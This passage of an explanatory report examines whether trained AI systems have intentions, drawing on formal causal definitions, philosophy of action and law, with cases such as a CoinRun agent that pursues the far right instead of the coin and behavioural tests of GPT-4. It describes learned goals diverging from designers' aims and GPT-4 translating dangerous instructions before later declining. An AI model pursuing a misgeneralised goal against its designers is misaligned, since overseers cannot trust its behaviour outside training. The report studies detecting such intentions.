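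This gives some support to the view that a policy has its own intention, because something inside the network functions partly as we would expect a goal to. Having several goals is not a serious problem in itself, because Definition 6 allows an agent to intend different outcomes in different settings, as the spy does when she sends submarines east or west. But the more freely we let the goal vary with the context, the easier it becomes to fit an intention to any behaviour.

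### Which system adapts?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as something that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

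In one of their examples, a mouse stands on the middle square in a row of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it goes left. If we instead put the cheese on the right with probability 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left.

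The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. If it still responds, it cares about the position itself.

We can ask the same kind of question about everyone and everything involved in CoinRun.

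| | Response when the coin may lie elsewhere | What it seems to pursue |
|---|---|---|
| The designers | They would change the training levels | Getting the coin |
| The training process, run again on varied levels | It produces an agent that goes to the coin | Reward for the coin |
| The original trained agent | It runs right as before | Getting as far right as possible |

The best argument that the trained agent's intention differs from its designers' is that the designers respond to the position of the coin and the agent does not. If we attribute aims by what a system's behaviour responds to, it would be odd to attribute the designers' aim to the agent. This argument does not depend on any claim about what the agent feels or understands.

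Kenton and colleagues, however, would leave the trained agent out of this table, because they write that a learned policy is in general not an agent on their definition, as it stops adapting when training ends. The training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. For instance, if the designers had awarded 10 points in every level regardless of what the agent did, training would not have favoured running. On this account, the training process pursues roughly what the specified objective rewards, and the finished policy pursues nothing. MacDermott and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, nevertheless list reinforcement learning policies among their examples of agents.

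Definition 13 has the same difficulty, since a policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and a trained network contains only one. An agent that fetches the coin wherever it lies follows the rule "go to the coin" in every level. Moving the coin changes the agent's route but not its policy, so on a strict reading of the definition, the agent behaviourally intends nothing. To reach their verdict, Ward and colleagues have to treat the agent's route through a particular level as its policy, and assume that the agent identifies its environment from the picture on the screen.

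This looser reading seems reasonable. If a woman sees that the road ahead is closed and takes another route, we say the intention is hers, even if the character that led her to do so was fixed years ago. Having an intention depends on being able to respond to present circumstances, and a finished network can do that to the extent that its circumstances appear on the screen.

### The thermostat

If responding to present circumstances is enough, though, a thermostat seems to have intentions. It switches the heating off when somebody lights a fire and the room is sure to stay warm, so on the looser reading of Definition 13, it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may attribute intention to any system that adapts.

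Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat on its own as an agent, because it would not adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. As the room got colder, it would keep turning the heater on and make things worse. They do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. But a CoinRun agent that has finished training would probably not adapt either if somebody swapped its left and right controls, so the same test would exclude it too.

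It is more sensible to see the difference as one of degree. MacDermott and colleagues describe a human as more of an agent than a fish, and a fish as more of an agent than a thermostat. They suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, how wide a range of changes it can handle, and how easily it can take on new goals. A thermostat adjusts one switch in response to one temperature, while the CoinRun agent adjusts a long series of runs and jumps to enemies and obstacles in levels it has never seen.

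Saying that the CoinRun agent is trying to get to the right helps us predict much of what it will do in an unfamiliar level, and it is hard to think of an equally short rule about which buttons it presses that would do the same. It is harmless to say that a thermostat intends to warm the room, but the rule "switch on below 20 degrees" already gives us all the information in that description.

A more serious problem with relying on adaptation is that Definition 13 requires the policy to change but not to improve. Suppose an agent is confused by an unfamiliar sign that the coin is guaranteed, and stands still. Its policy has changed, so it appears to have intended to get the coin. Theorem 14 avoids this result by assuming that the agent is optimal under every intervention, but we cannot assume that about a trained network in conditions unlike its training. A tester would need to check that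 the new behaviour makes sense for an agent that wanted the coin and now has it. That requires some idea of the agent's utility, which the behavioural definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

### An intention or a habit?

A policy that fails in new conditions may not be optimal there for any utility function we would recognise as a goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which were displayed in the corner of the screen.

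One could say that this agent wanted keys and mistook the display for more of them, or that it had a habit of heading for anything that looked like a key, which had worked well when keys were scarce. If it was a habit, heading for the display does not show that the agent intended to reach it, just as someone who reaches by habit for a light switch that has been moved is not trying to touch the bare wall.

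Every policy is optimal for some utility function. We can assign the same utility to everything, or give the agent a point whenever it makes exactly the moves it does make. Neither function gives the agent an intention to bring anything about. If everything has the same utility, the alternatives are already as good as the agent's policy without any result being guaranteed, so the agent intends no result. If the utility depends only on the moves, the arrow to the utility node comes straight from the decision, and Theorem 10 rules out an intention towards anything the moves cause. A utility function of this second kind describes a habit quite well. We should therefore ask whether a utility function for results describes the system better than one for moves.

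A utility function can still describe an agent with mixed aims. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, in episodes so short that monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after most of the monsters had gone, when it could have been collecting apples, though it could have pursued shields more single-mindedly. A utility function that gives some weight to both apples and shields could describe this behaviour reasonably well, even though the designers never rewarded the agent for picking up a shield.

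Langosco and colleagues formally compare the two kinds of description. They calculate how probable a path would be if the system were an *agent* pursuing one of many possible goals, and how probable if it were a *device* following a fixed rule that maps what it sees to how it moves. They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid. When the goal had moved but the paths still led efficiently to its old position, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the system was an agent. When the paths wandered at random until they happened to meet a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07.

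This favours treating competent misgeneralisation as the pursuit of a goal, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the figures. The researchers generated the paths themselves to imitate different kinds of failure, rather than taking them from trained networks. Their devices could detect only what kind of square lay directly ahead, so none could have contained the rule "go to the top corner from wherever you are". Langosco and colleagues also say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Kenton and colleagues object more generally that methods of this sort consider only what a system actually does, so they may wrongly classify a rule that succeeds by luck as an agent.

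Even when a policy seems to pursue a result, it may be unclear which one. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an apparent preference for shape arose from the colour channel that a network had arbitrarily used to detect its target. It also reports that agents trained the same way from different random seeds could behave differently in new conditions.

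The view can accommodate differences between seeds, since two people with the same upbringing can also want different things. The dependence on colour channels is harder to accommodate. If an agent goes to a line only because the line shows up in the colour channel the agent happens to use, then "it wants the line" and "it wants the yellow thing" may both be wrong. The agent has a reliable way of finding what it found in training, and there may be no further fact about which feature of that object it was after.

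The CoinRun agent is a better candidate for an intention, because it gets past many different obstacles and keeps making progress to the right. If it merely had a habit of pressing the right-hand button, it would presumably run into the first enemy. A more direct test would put the agent on a conveyor belt that was certain to carry it to the far right, in a version of the game where running had always carried a penalty. The agent would need to see the belt and to have learned how belts work. If it then stood still, that would be good evidence that it had been running to reach the far right. If it kept running, we would have more reason to call the running a habit. None of the CoinRun experiments described here included this test.

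## The view that only the people behind a system have intentions

If somebody ran the conveyor-belt test and the CoinRun agent stood still, we could still deny that it ever intended to reach the far right. On the view that only people have intentions, the test would show that the agent steers towards a place, as a homing missile does, but an intention takes more than steering. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. Michael Bratman thought that an intention is a commitment that settles what to do and shapes later plans. The formal definitions don't require an agent to have this kind of self-knowledge or commitment.

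### Knowing what one is doing

We can usually tell that we are raising an arm without looking. Anscombe, in *Intention*, calls this "non-observational knowledge". It can extend to causes, as when someone can say at once what made her jump. But a person whose leg jerks as she falls asleep knows in this way only that it moved, not why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when we act on purpose we are immediately aware of our goals as well as our movements.

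In one of Anscombe's examples, a shopper fills his basket while a detective follows him and lists what he takes. Thompson (1998) explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the detective corrects a mistake by changing his list to match the basket, whereas the shopper corrects one by changing what is in the basket.

Anyone who applies a counterfactual test to an agent is in the detective's position, because he changes something, watches what the agent does, and records what it seems to be after. He may be right, but his method works equally well whether or not the agent has intentions of its own. The shopper can say why he picked up the butter without studying his own behaviour.

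Anscombe emphasizes the question "Why?". If we ask the man at the pump why he is moving his arm, he can reply that he is pumping. If we ask why he is pumping, he can say that he is filling the cistern, and if we ask why again, that he is earning his wage. When he reasoned about how to earn his wage, he would have gone through the same steps in reverse.

The formal definitions capture part of this. Anscombe points out that one action has many descriptions, and that the agent may know it under some and not others. A subjective causal model can represent that, which is why Louis does not intend to run over his uncle if he mistakes him for a stranger. But the model does not require Louis to know his own reasons. The CoinRun agent turns a picture into a move and cannot answer the question "Why?". A chatbot can answer, but we would have to find out whether its answer comes from whatever produced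 the action or is a plausible guess, like one the detective might make.

This requirement may be too strict. Most of us would say that a dog scratching at the door wants to go out, even though it can't tell us why it scratches. The encyclopedia's list of levels of action puts a spider's goal-directed activity below intentional action, and the CoinRun agent might belong at the same level. If so, the agent would still have a goal of its own that differed from its designers', even if we didn't call that goal an intention.

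Anscombe thought it implausible that "intention" has different senses when we speak of plans for the future, of acting intentionally, and of the intention with which someone acts, so she would probably not have treated the last as a separate topic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main task for philosophers of intention is to find what unites these uses. If they are closely connected, it is doubtful that a system could act with an intention while lacking any plans or any knowledge of what it is doing.

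However, her ideas don't by themselves restrict intention to people. Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, cite her when they object to representing an intention as one more variable in a causal model. They treat an agent as acting on a causal system from outside, and compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had left the system alone. For example, if a room is comfortable in every kind of weather, somebody is presumably turning on the heater when it would otherwise be cold. Compagno and Zennaro suggest that such methods might help to detect a language model interacting with tools. But they assume that the agent knows the true causal structure of the system it acts on, which nobody has shown of the CoinRun agent.

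### Intention as a commitment

Bratman's theory begins with the difference between desire and intention. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises it, a desire concerns a state an agent might prefer, while an intention commits the agent to a course of action and limits what it will consider afterwards.

Suppose a woman has to visit her sister on Friday, and the train and the bus would suit her equally well. On Monday she decides to take the train. She then stops considering the bus, looks up train times, and turns down a lunch that would make her miss the train. Her decision made neither option better or worse, so a test that compares only their expected utilities can't detect it.

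In 1990, Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* built this idea into a logic. It represents an agent's beliefs as the set of possible worlds that the agent thinks might be actual, and its choices as those worlds in the set that it has chosen to aim for. Something is a goal of the agent if it comes true in every chosen world. An intention is a *persistent* goal, one that the agent keeps until it has achieved the goal, knows that the goal is impossible, or no longer has the reason for pursuing it. Cohen and Levesque construct intention from choice and commitment, so Ward and colleagues' complaint that logics of this kind usually take intention as basic does not quite apply here.

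*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the roles that intentions play in this theory. An intention gives the agent a problem to solve, such as how to get to the station. It rules out conflicting intentions, such as going to the lunch. It also leads the agent to keep track of whether its efforts are working, so the woman looks for the next train if hers is cancelled.

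The theory also allows an agent to expect a side effect without intending it. Bob is committed to getting the insurance money, so if his first match goes out, he will strike another. He also expects his fire to destroy Alice's car, but he is not committed to destroying it. If she drives away before he lights the fire, he will stop expecting the car to burn and will not go after it, even though he still could.

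The original CoinRun agent does badly by this standard because it had no memory of earlier screens, so it could not have decided to go right and then stuck to that decision. Ward and colleagues say that an agent that chooses a whole policy is committed to its later decisions. But a fixed policy is not much like the woman's commitment to the train, because she keeps to her plan despite being able to reconsider it, an ability the network never had.

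Language agents, discussed in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), come closer. They combine a language model with additional software that lets the system plan over a long period. One group operates in a simulated town called Smallville. These agents record what they observe, reflect on it, and make plans that suit their goals and beliefs, which is roughly the kind of practical reasoning Bratman describes.

In *The Phantom Agent*, an article about AI and legal responsibility, Gervais and Nay (2026) tested whether such a system keeps to its goal when things go wrong. They told an AI agent to build a working server with a login system, then sabotaged the work with missing software, permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. It hardly ever repeated a command that had failed, and it often referred to earlier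 failures when it tried something new. It succeeded most often under the worst sabotage, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to find a completely different method.

This behaviour fits Cohen and Levesque's account fairly well, since the agent solved problems and kept track of its failures. But the experiment involved only one task, and the goal came from the researchers' instructions. The result is evidence that a system can keep pursuing a goal that a person gives it, which someone who thinks only the people behind a system have intentions could accept.

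### Shanahan's warning

Ward and colleagues cite the AI researcher Murray Shanahan as warning against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan himself lists "knows", "believes" and "thinks", but part of his argument concerns intention.

Shanahan compares a man and a simple question-answering program, both of which reply that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The man knows who asked him and what she wants to find out, and he answers in order to tell her. The program contains a language model, which estimates what words are likely to come next in a text, and software that passes it questions and returns the result. He argues that the program has no such "communicative intent", because it doesn't know that a person asked the question or that anyone will read the answer.

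In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's terms, the man would have had no reason to speak if his friend had been going to learn the answer anyway. To say the same of the program, we would have to include her knowledge in its causal model, but Shanahan argues that the program has no conception of her knowledge. His warning is therefore a reason to doubt a model we would otherwise take for granted when applying the formal definitions.

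Shanahan accepts that a system based on a language model might in principle deserve to be described in terms of beliefs and intentions, so he does not claim that only people could have intentions. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he adds that he is concerned with how we use words, not with what such systems really are. He thinks we need less caution about the word "belief" as systems gain the ability to see, look things up, run programs and control a body. This is a little more permissive than the original paper, where he urged as much caution about robots that contain language models as about chatbots.

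Shanahan's warning is most useful where a system's fluency might mislead us. *LLMorphism* (2026) notes that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are using a machine, and suggests that conversation strengthens this tendency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends another of Shanahan's ideas, that we think of a chatbot's conversation as role-play, but agrees that this doesn't rule out artificial minds. The CoinRun agent can't talk, so if we are tempted to credit it with an intention, it is because of where it goes.

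### Risky agents without intentions

The question matters in law because liability often depends on what somebody intended. If a program has no intentions and its owner did not intend the harm, there may be nobody to hold liable. Ayres and Balkin (2024) want to prevent this. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they say they think current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do, and that human beings are always the responsible parties. They propose that courts judge those who design, train and use the programs by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care, regardless of what they intended.

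Suppose a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a politician. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Ayres and Balkin say it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. They would ask whether its developers had tested it properly and installed reasonable filters.

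Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law sometimes takes account of a defendant's actual state of mind. For speech, the main reason is that a stricter rule might frighten people out of saying something worthwhile, but programs have no freedom of speech to protect. They add that using a program in place of a human employee should not allow anyone to take less care.

They do allow courts to attribute intentions to programs where necessary, by presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Far more consequences count as intended under this presumption than under the formal definitions. Bob, for example, would count as intending to destroy Alice's car. The presumption may be a good way to assign liability, but it doesn't help establish what a system was trying to achieve.

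Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the position that AI systems cannot have intentions because they lack mental states. Gervais and Nay reply that intent in law has never been simply a matter of what goes on in somebody's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm claimed the agreement was a joke, but the court enforced the contract because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although corporations don't have minds. So Gervais and Nay think courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes.

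The two articles disagree less than they seem to, since both would let courts attribute intentions to programs while holding people responsible for the results. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) depart further from the idea that a program is only somebody's tool. They describe AI agents as a new type of actor and want developers to design them to obey the law. To obey a law against attempted fraud, for example, an agent would need some way to tell whether its own plans amounted to an attempt.

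### What the designers intended

The formal definitions can represent the view that only people have intentions if we give the diagram a single decision node, for the designers' choice of whether to deploy the system. The trained policy then becomes an equation that maps the layout of a level to a result. It is a mechanism, like the switch on Hank's trolley track. Because the policy makes no decision in this model, it can't have an intention under these definitions.

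Suppose the designers expect the system to collect the coin with probability 0.95 and to collide otherwise. They value the coin at 10, a collision at −20, and the act of deploying at −1. The expected value of deploying is then 9.5 − 1 − 1 = 7.5, and the value of not deploying is 0. As usual, we ask whether not deploying would be at least as good as deploying if some result were guaranteed.

| What we guarantee, as if the designers had deployed the system | Value of not deploying |
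|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The coin, whenever the system would have got it | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| The collision, whenever it would have happened | 0.05 × −20 = −1 |
| Both | 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 |

If the designers were going to get the coin anyway, not deploying would be worth 9.5, which is more than the 7.5 from deploying. They would therefore not deploy, which means they intend the system to get the coin. If the collisions were going to happen anyway, not deploying would be worth −1 and the designers would still deploy, so they do not intend the collisions. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also remove their reason to deploy, but the set containing both is not minimal, because guaranteeing the coin alone is enough.

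The result also holds if the system is less reliable. If it gets the coin with probability p, deployment is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) − 1, or 30p − 21, which is positive only if p is above 0.7. For any such p, a guaranteed coin is worth 10p, which is more than 30p − 21, while a guaranteed collision is never worth more than 0. Designers with these values who choose to deploy therefore always intend the coin and never the collision, even if they expect a collision in one game in four.

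This helps to explain why Ayres and Balkin prefer objective standards. Designers who accept a collision in every fourth game may well be negligent, but we can't establish that by asking what they intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate measure of blameworthiness does depend on how often collisions happen. It is the amount by which the agent's action raised the probability of the bad outcome, reduced if the alternative would have been more costly. Deploying raises the probability of a collision from 0 to 0.05, and not deploying saves the cost of deployment. The designers are therefore blameworthy for the collision to degree 0.05, unless we count the lost coin as a cost of not deploying. With a collision in every fourth game, the degree would be 0.25.

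The view that only people have intentions is strongest on the question of who can answer for what happened. The designers can explain why they released the system, pay compensation or lose their jobs. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but has always dealt with them through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced.

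### Which designers?

In practice, "the designers" are many people, and often several firms, although this report has so far given them one set of beliefs and one utility function. Ayres and Balkin describe how one company may train a general language model, another may adapt it, and a third may offer it to the public. They would adjust each company's duties to its part in the process.

Intentions can differ even within one firm. Suppose the engineers want the system to get the coin, but a manager who doesn't care about the coin decides whether to release it. She gets a bonus worth 5 to her for releasing it on time and bears the same cost of 1, so releasing it is worth 4 to her. If somebody guaranteed the coin without a release, holding the system back would still be worth 0 to her. She would still release it, so she doesn't intend it to get the coin.

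Gervais and Nay explain that courts can combine what several employees knew, or attribute one employee's state of mind to the whole company. These legal fictions are sensible, but they don't show that the firm's members built the system with a single intention. Anyone who says that a trained system's intention is really its designers' has to say which designers they mean.

### What nobody intended

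Suppose next that the designers release the CoinRun agent into levels where the coin lies on a ledge. They believe it will go to the coin, but it runs to the far right. They did not intend this, since they had no reason to want it there. (If they had known exactly where it would run, a lawyer might say they obliquely intended it.) They did not intend the collisions either, so in terms of what people intended, a collision and a run to the far right are the same kind of event.

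Yet hitting an enemy and reaching the far right differ in a way that matters to anyone who deals with the system. If an engineer removes an enemy that the agent was about to hit, the collision doesn't happen. If she puts a new obstacle between the agent and the far right, the agent will probably jump over it and still get there. The agent reliably steers towards the far right, although no person wanted it to go there.

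A defender of the view might say that a machine's aims always come from people. Gervais and Nay cite the philosopher John Searle for a similar claim about meaning, that whatever meaning a computer's states seem to have comes from its designers. If aims work the same way, the CoinRun agent should have inherited the aim of getting the coin. The defender can reply that it did but is a faulty coin-collector, just as a clock that runs fast is a faulty timekeeper and isn't aiming at the wrong time.

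This is a reasonable account of what is wrong with the agent, but it doesn't help much to predict what the agent will do next. If somebody slows the fast clock by lengthening its pendulum, the clock doesn't look for another way to stay ahead, whereas the agent gets around many of the obstacles designers put in front of it.

The same problem arises in criminal law. Ashton borrows the term *hard AI crime* from Abbott and Sarch. It refers to harm that an algorithm causes without any programmer or owner telling it to, and that would be criminal if a person caused it with the required state of mind. An owner who intends the harm is as guilty as if they had used any other tool. But if the owner did not intend it, perhaps no one is criminally responsible. The owner can't be an accessory either, because that requires someone else to have committed a crime, and the law does not recognise algorithms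 as criminals.

Ashton thinks a definition of intent for algorithms would be useful even if people remain the only defendants. Courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if she knew it. An accepted test of what an algorithm intends would make it harder for its owner to claim ignorance. So one reason to attribute intentions to systems might be to hold people responsible for what those systems do.

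### Reasons and predictions

Ward and colleagues have a direct reply to much of the philosophical case. They set out to formalise an agent's reasons for choosing what it did, which they distinguish from intentional mental states and from intentions for the future. *Towards Responsible AI* also leaves beliefs and states of mind out of its model, though it takes most of its inspiration from Bratman. If this is all that "intends" means, the CoinRun agent's lack of plans and self-knowledge is no objection.

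Ward and colleagues also think that a testable definition of "intention" is better than avoiding the word. Other researchers have written that a system "acts as if" it were pursuing an incentive, and Ward and colleagues object that it is not clear exactly what this means. The objection is fair, since the phrase gives us no way to settle a disagreement about what the system is pursuing. But a definition does not control what readers take the word to imply. If an engineer reports that a system "intended to deceive" a customer, most people will imagine much more than a policy that would change under a certain intervention.

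The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a more general defence. We take what he calls the *intentional stance* when we interpret something's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. For Dennett, we can properly attribute a belief or an intention if doing so lets us predict the behaviour well, and no further fact about an inner state is needed. On this approach, "it is trying to get to the far right" describes the CoinRun agent better than "it is trying to get the coin", because it lets us predict correctly where the agent will go, while a prediction based on the designers' intentions would have been wrong.

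Shanahan accepts that the intentional stance is often harmless. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, and nobody takes this literally. He worries that people are less careful about language models, because the models behave so much like us. We need the same care when we describe the CoinRun agent. Attributing an intention to it lets us predict that it will run past the coin, but we can't infer that it knows where it is going, decided to go there, or could ever be held responsible for doing so.

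## What tests of behaviour can show about a learned intention

Attributing an intention to a trained system means predicting what it will do when circumstances change, and researchers can test that prediction by changing them. The difficulty is making one outcome certain while leaving everything else the same. In a video game, this may mean rebuilding the level. With a language model, adding a sentence to the prompt may be enough. Ward and colleagues used such sentences to test GPT-4, a 2023 model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones.

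### An ambulance and a banana

Ward and colleagues treat the prompt as GPT-4's environment and the reply as its policy in that environment. They record a reply, add a sentence to the prompt that guarantees some outcome, and see whether the meaning of the reply changes.

In one prompt, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek medical help, because its advice changed once help was certain. OpenAI presumably wanted the same thing, since it trained GPT-4 to be helpful and harmless. So this kind of test can also show that a system shares its designers' intention.

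But GPT-4 may simply have learned to follow a mention of an ambulance with a list of things to do while waiting, a pattern that is presumably common in the first-aid advice in its training text. To check, a tester could guarantee help in less familiar ways. The user might write from a hospital waiting room, or mention that a doctor is kneeling beside him. If the advice changed in the same way each time, a learned association with the word "ambulance" would be a much less likely explanation.

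In the next test, which has a better comparison, the researchers instruct GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. The user asks what to have for breakfast, and GPT-4 invites him to guess a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already suggests a banana, GPT-4 agrees and stops hinting. If it suggests an apple, GPT-4 approves but still hints at a yellow fruit that monkeys love. Both versions add a fruit to the question, but only the banana achieves the goal and ends the hinting. The word "once" matters because, if the instruction had been to make the user say "banana" as often as possible, a single mention would not have guaranteed the outcome, and further hints would not have been evidence against the intention.

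GPT-4 got this goal from its prompt, so the result shows little about what its training made it pursue in general. OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to follow instructions. It did not want anybody to say "banana"; that goal came from an instruction somebody else gave.

In a variation, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. It wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, hinted at the animal, and moved on to the banana once he had said it. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended "monkey" as a means. That is probably right, but the conversation did not properly test it, because nothing guaranteed that the user would say "monkey" without GPT-4's help. He said it because GPT-4 had prompted him to, and moving on to the next step was part of the original plan, not a change of policy. In a proper test,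 the user would mention a monkey before GPT-4 had said anything. The written reasoning is also some evidence, though the researchers had asked for it and it may not describe what produced the hints.

The demonstrations also rely on the claim that GPT-4 is roughly the ideal agent for which behavioural and subjective intention coincide. Ward and colleagues support this claim by arguing that GPT-4 adapts to the contents of its prompt and copes with tasks as different as programming and translation. They also cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent which stays close to optimal across many changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. But an agent can do well at many tasks without responding optimally to every intervention, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that replies can depend on small details of the prompt.

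### The translation that GPT-4 refused

A user asks GPT-4 to translate dangerous technical instructions from French into English, and GPT-4 does so. When the user adds that he already knows how to do what the text describes, GPT-4 declines. Because the reply changes once the added sentence guarantees that the user has the knowledge, the behavioural definition, taken at face value, implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to give him dangerous knowledge.

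The definition gives this result if we assume that GPT-4's goal and beliefs stayed the same throughout. If GPT-4 had wanted the user to have the knowledge, it would have had no reason to translate once he had it. If it didn't care whether he had it, the added sentence should have made no difference. If it had wanted to keep the knowledge from him, it should have been more willing to translate once he already had it. Only the first of these fits a refusal. Anyone who finds this result absurd therefore has to say that the added sentence changed either GPT-4's beliefs or its goal.

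Ward and colleagues consider both readings. On the first, GPT-4 initially failed to connect the text with anything dangerous, much as Louis failed to recognise the pedestrian as his uncle. The added sentence corrected its causal model by naming the danger, so GPT-4 had not intended to give the user dangerous knowledge. On the second, GPT-4 understood the text from the start but was more concerned with helpfulness, and the added sentence made it give more weight to harmlessness. In that case, they say, it may have intended the user to learn what the text described.

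Even on the second reading, this does not follow from the refusal. Suppose the French text is a cake recipe, and the user adds that he already knows how to make the cake. GPT-4 would presumably translate it anyway, because he asked for a translation. If so, the danger made the difference in the dangerous case, not the user's existing knowledge. Ward and colleagues do not report such a comparison, but it would be easy to make. The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and drew attention to what the text was about, and the comparison would separate these two effects.

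It is hard in general to tell a change of belief from a change of goal, because any finite record of behaviour is consistent with many combinations of mental states (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*). A woman who walks past a café may not want coffee, or she may think the café is shut.

Doering and colleagues trained a neural network to tell these cases apart in a simulated town with 24 places to visit, in six categories. Every place is open, but each simulated walker wrongly believes that some are closed. The network receives ten of a walker's earlier trips, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It estimates what the walker likes and which places she thinks are open, then predicts her destination from those estimates and the current path. A walker who used to visit the café but has recently stayed away probably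 thinks it is closed. When the researchers altered the network's estimate of a walker's preferences, the predicted destinations shifted towards the newly preferred category. When they marked a place as closed in its estimate of her beliefs, the network predicted that destination less often, though the effects were not simple.

Two features of the simulation make this possible. First, the researchers trained the network on the walkers' actual beliefs and preferences, which they knew because they had written the simulator. They do not claim that behaviour alone would have been enough. Second, a walker's preferences never change, so a new habit is evidence of a new belief. Nobody has a list of GPT-4's actual beliefs to train on, and the two readings of the translation case differ on whether its preferences stayed the same.

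### How close a policy comes to the best one

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, avoid asking what a system believes or wants. They begin with an outcome that somebody suspects it of intending, such as a collision, and calculate how close its policy comes to the best possible policy for bringing that outcome about. They need a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states of the world and gives the probability of each next state after each action. From this, software can calculate three probabilities of reaching the outcome: the highest that any policy could achieve (P_max), the lowest (P_min), and the one that the system's own policy achieves (P). Two measures follow:

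- Agency = P_max − P_min
- Intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

*Agency* is how much the system's choice of policy could change the probability of an outcome. The *intention quotient* is where its own policy falls between the worst and the best policies for reaching that outcome. If the worst policy reaches the outcome with probability 0.1, the best with 0.9 and the system's own with 0.8, then agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the intention quotient is (0.8 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.875.

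A high quotient means little when the system had hardly any influence, so the assessment must also include agency. If the best policy gives a probability of 0.92, the worst 0.90, and the system's own 0.92, the quotient is 1, the maximum, but the system could have changed the probability by only two percentage points. For a sequence of states, Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each state's quotient by its agency. If the state in the first example comes before one with an agency of 0.1 and a quotient of 0.2, the overall quotient is (0.8 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.9 = 0.8, so the second state lowers it only from 0.875 to 0.8.

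A system that had perfect knowledge and intended an outcome would always score 1. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, gives three reasons to accept a lower score as evidence of intention. Training may have stopped early, the system may be balancing several goals, or the model it trained on may differ from the one the analyst uses.

### Did the car mean to hit the pedestrian?

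Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated collision. A car drives down a slippery road where a parked truck hides a pedestrian, who steps onto the crossing and gets hit. The car's policy had a quotient of 0.73 for the collision, but its agency was only 0.18, because no driver could have done much to change the outcome on that road. The researchers had decided in advance to require an agency of at least 0.5, and to count a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. By those thresholds, the test of the original collision was inconclusive.

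They then generated similar collisions in which the road was more or less slippery, the pedestrian was more or less hesitant, or the truck was gone. In some of these the driver had much more control. With 21 scenarios, including the original one, the averages reached 0.84 for the quotient and 0.50 for agency, and the method found evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. They also compared this policy with two others. (The figures for the first driver differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate comparison.)

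| How the driver behaves | Scenarios examined | Agency | Intention quotient | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
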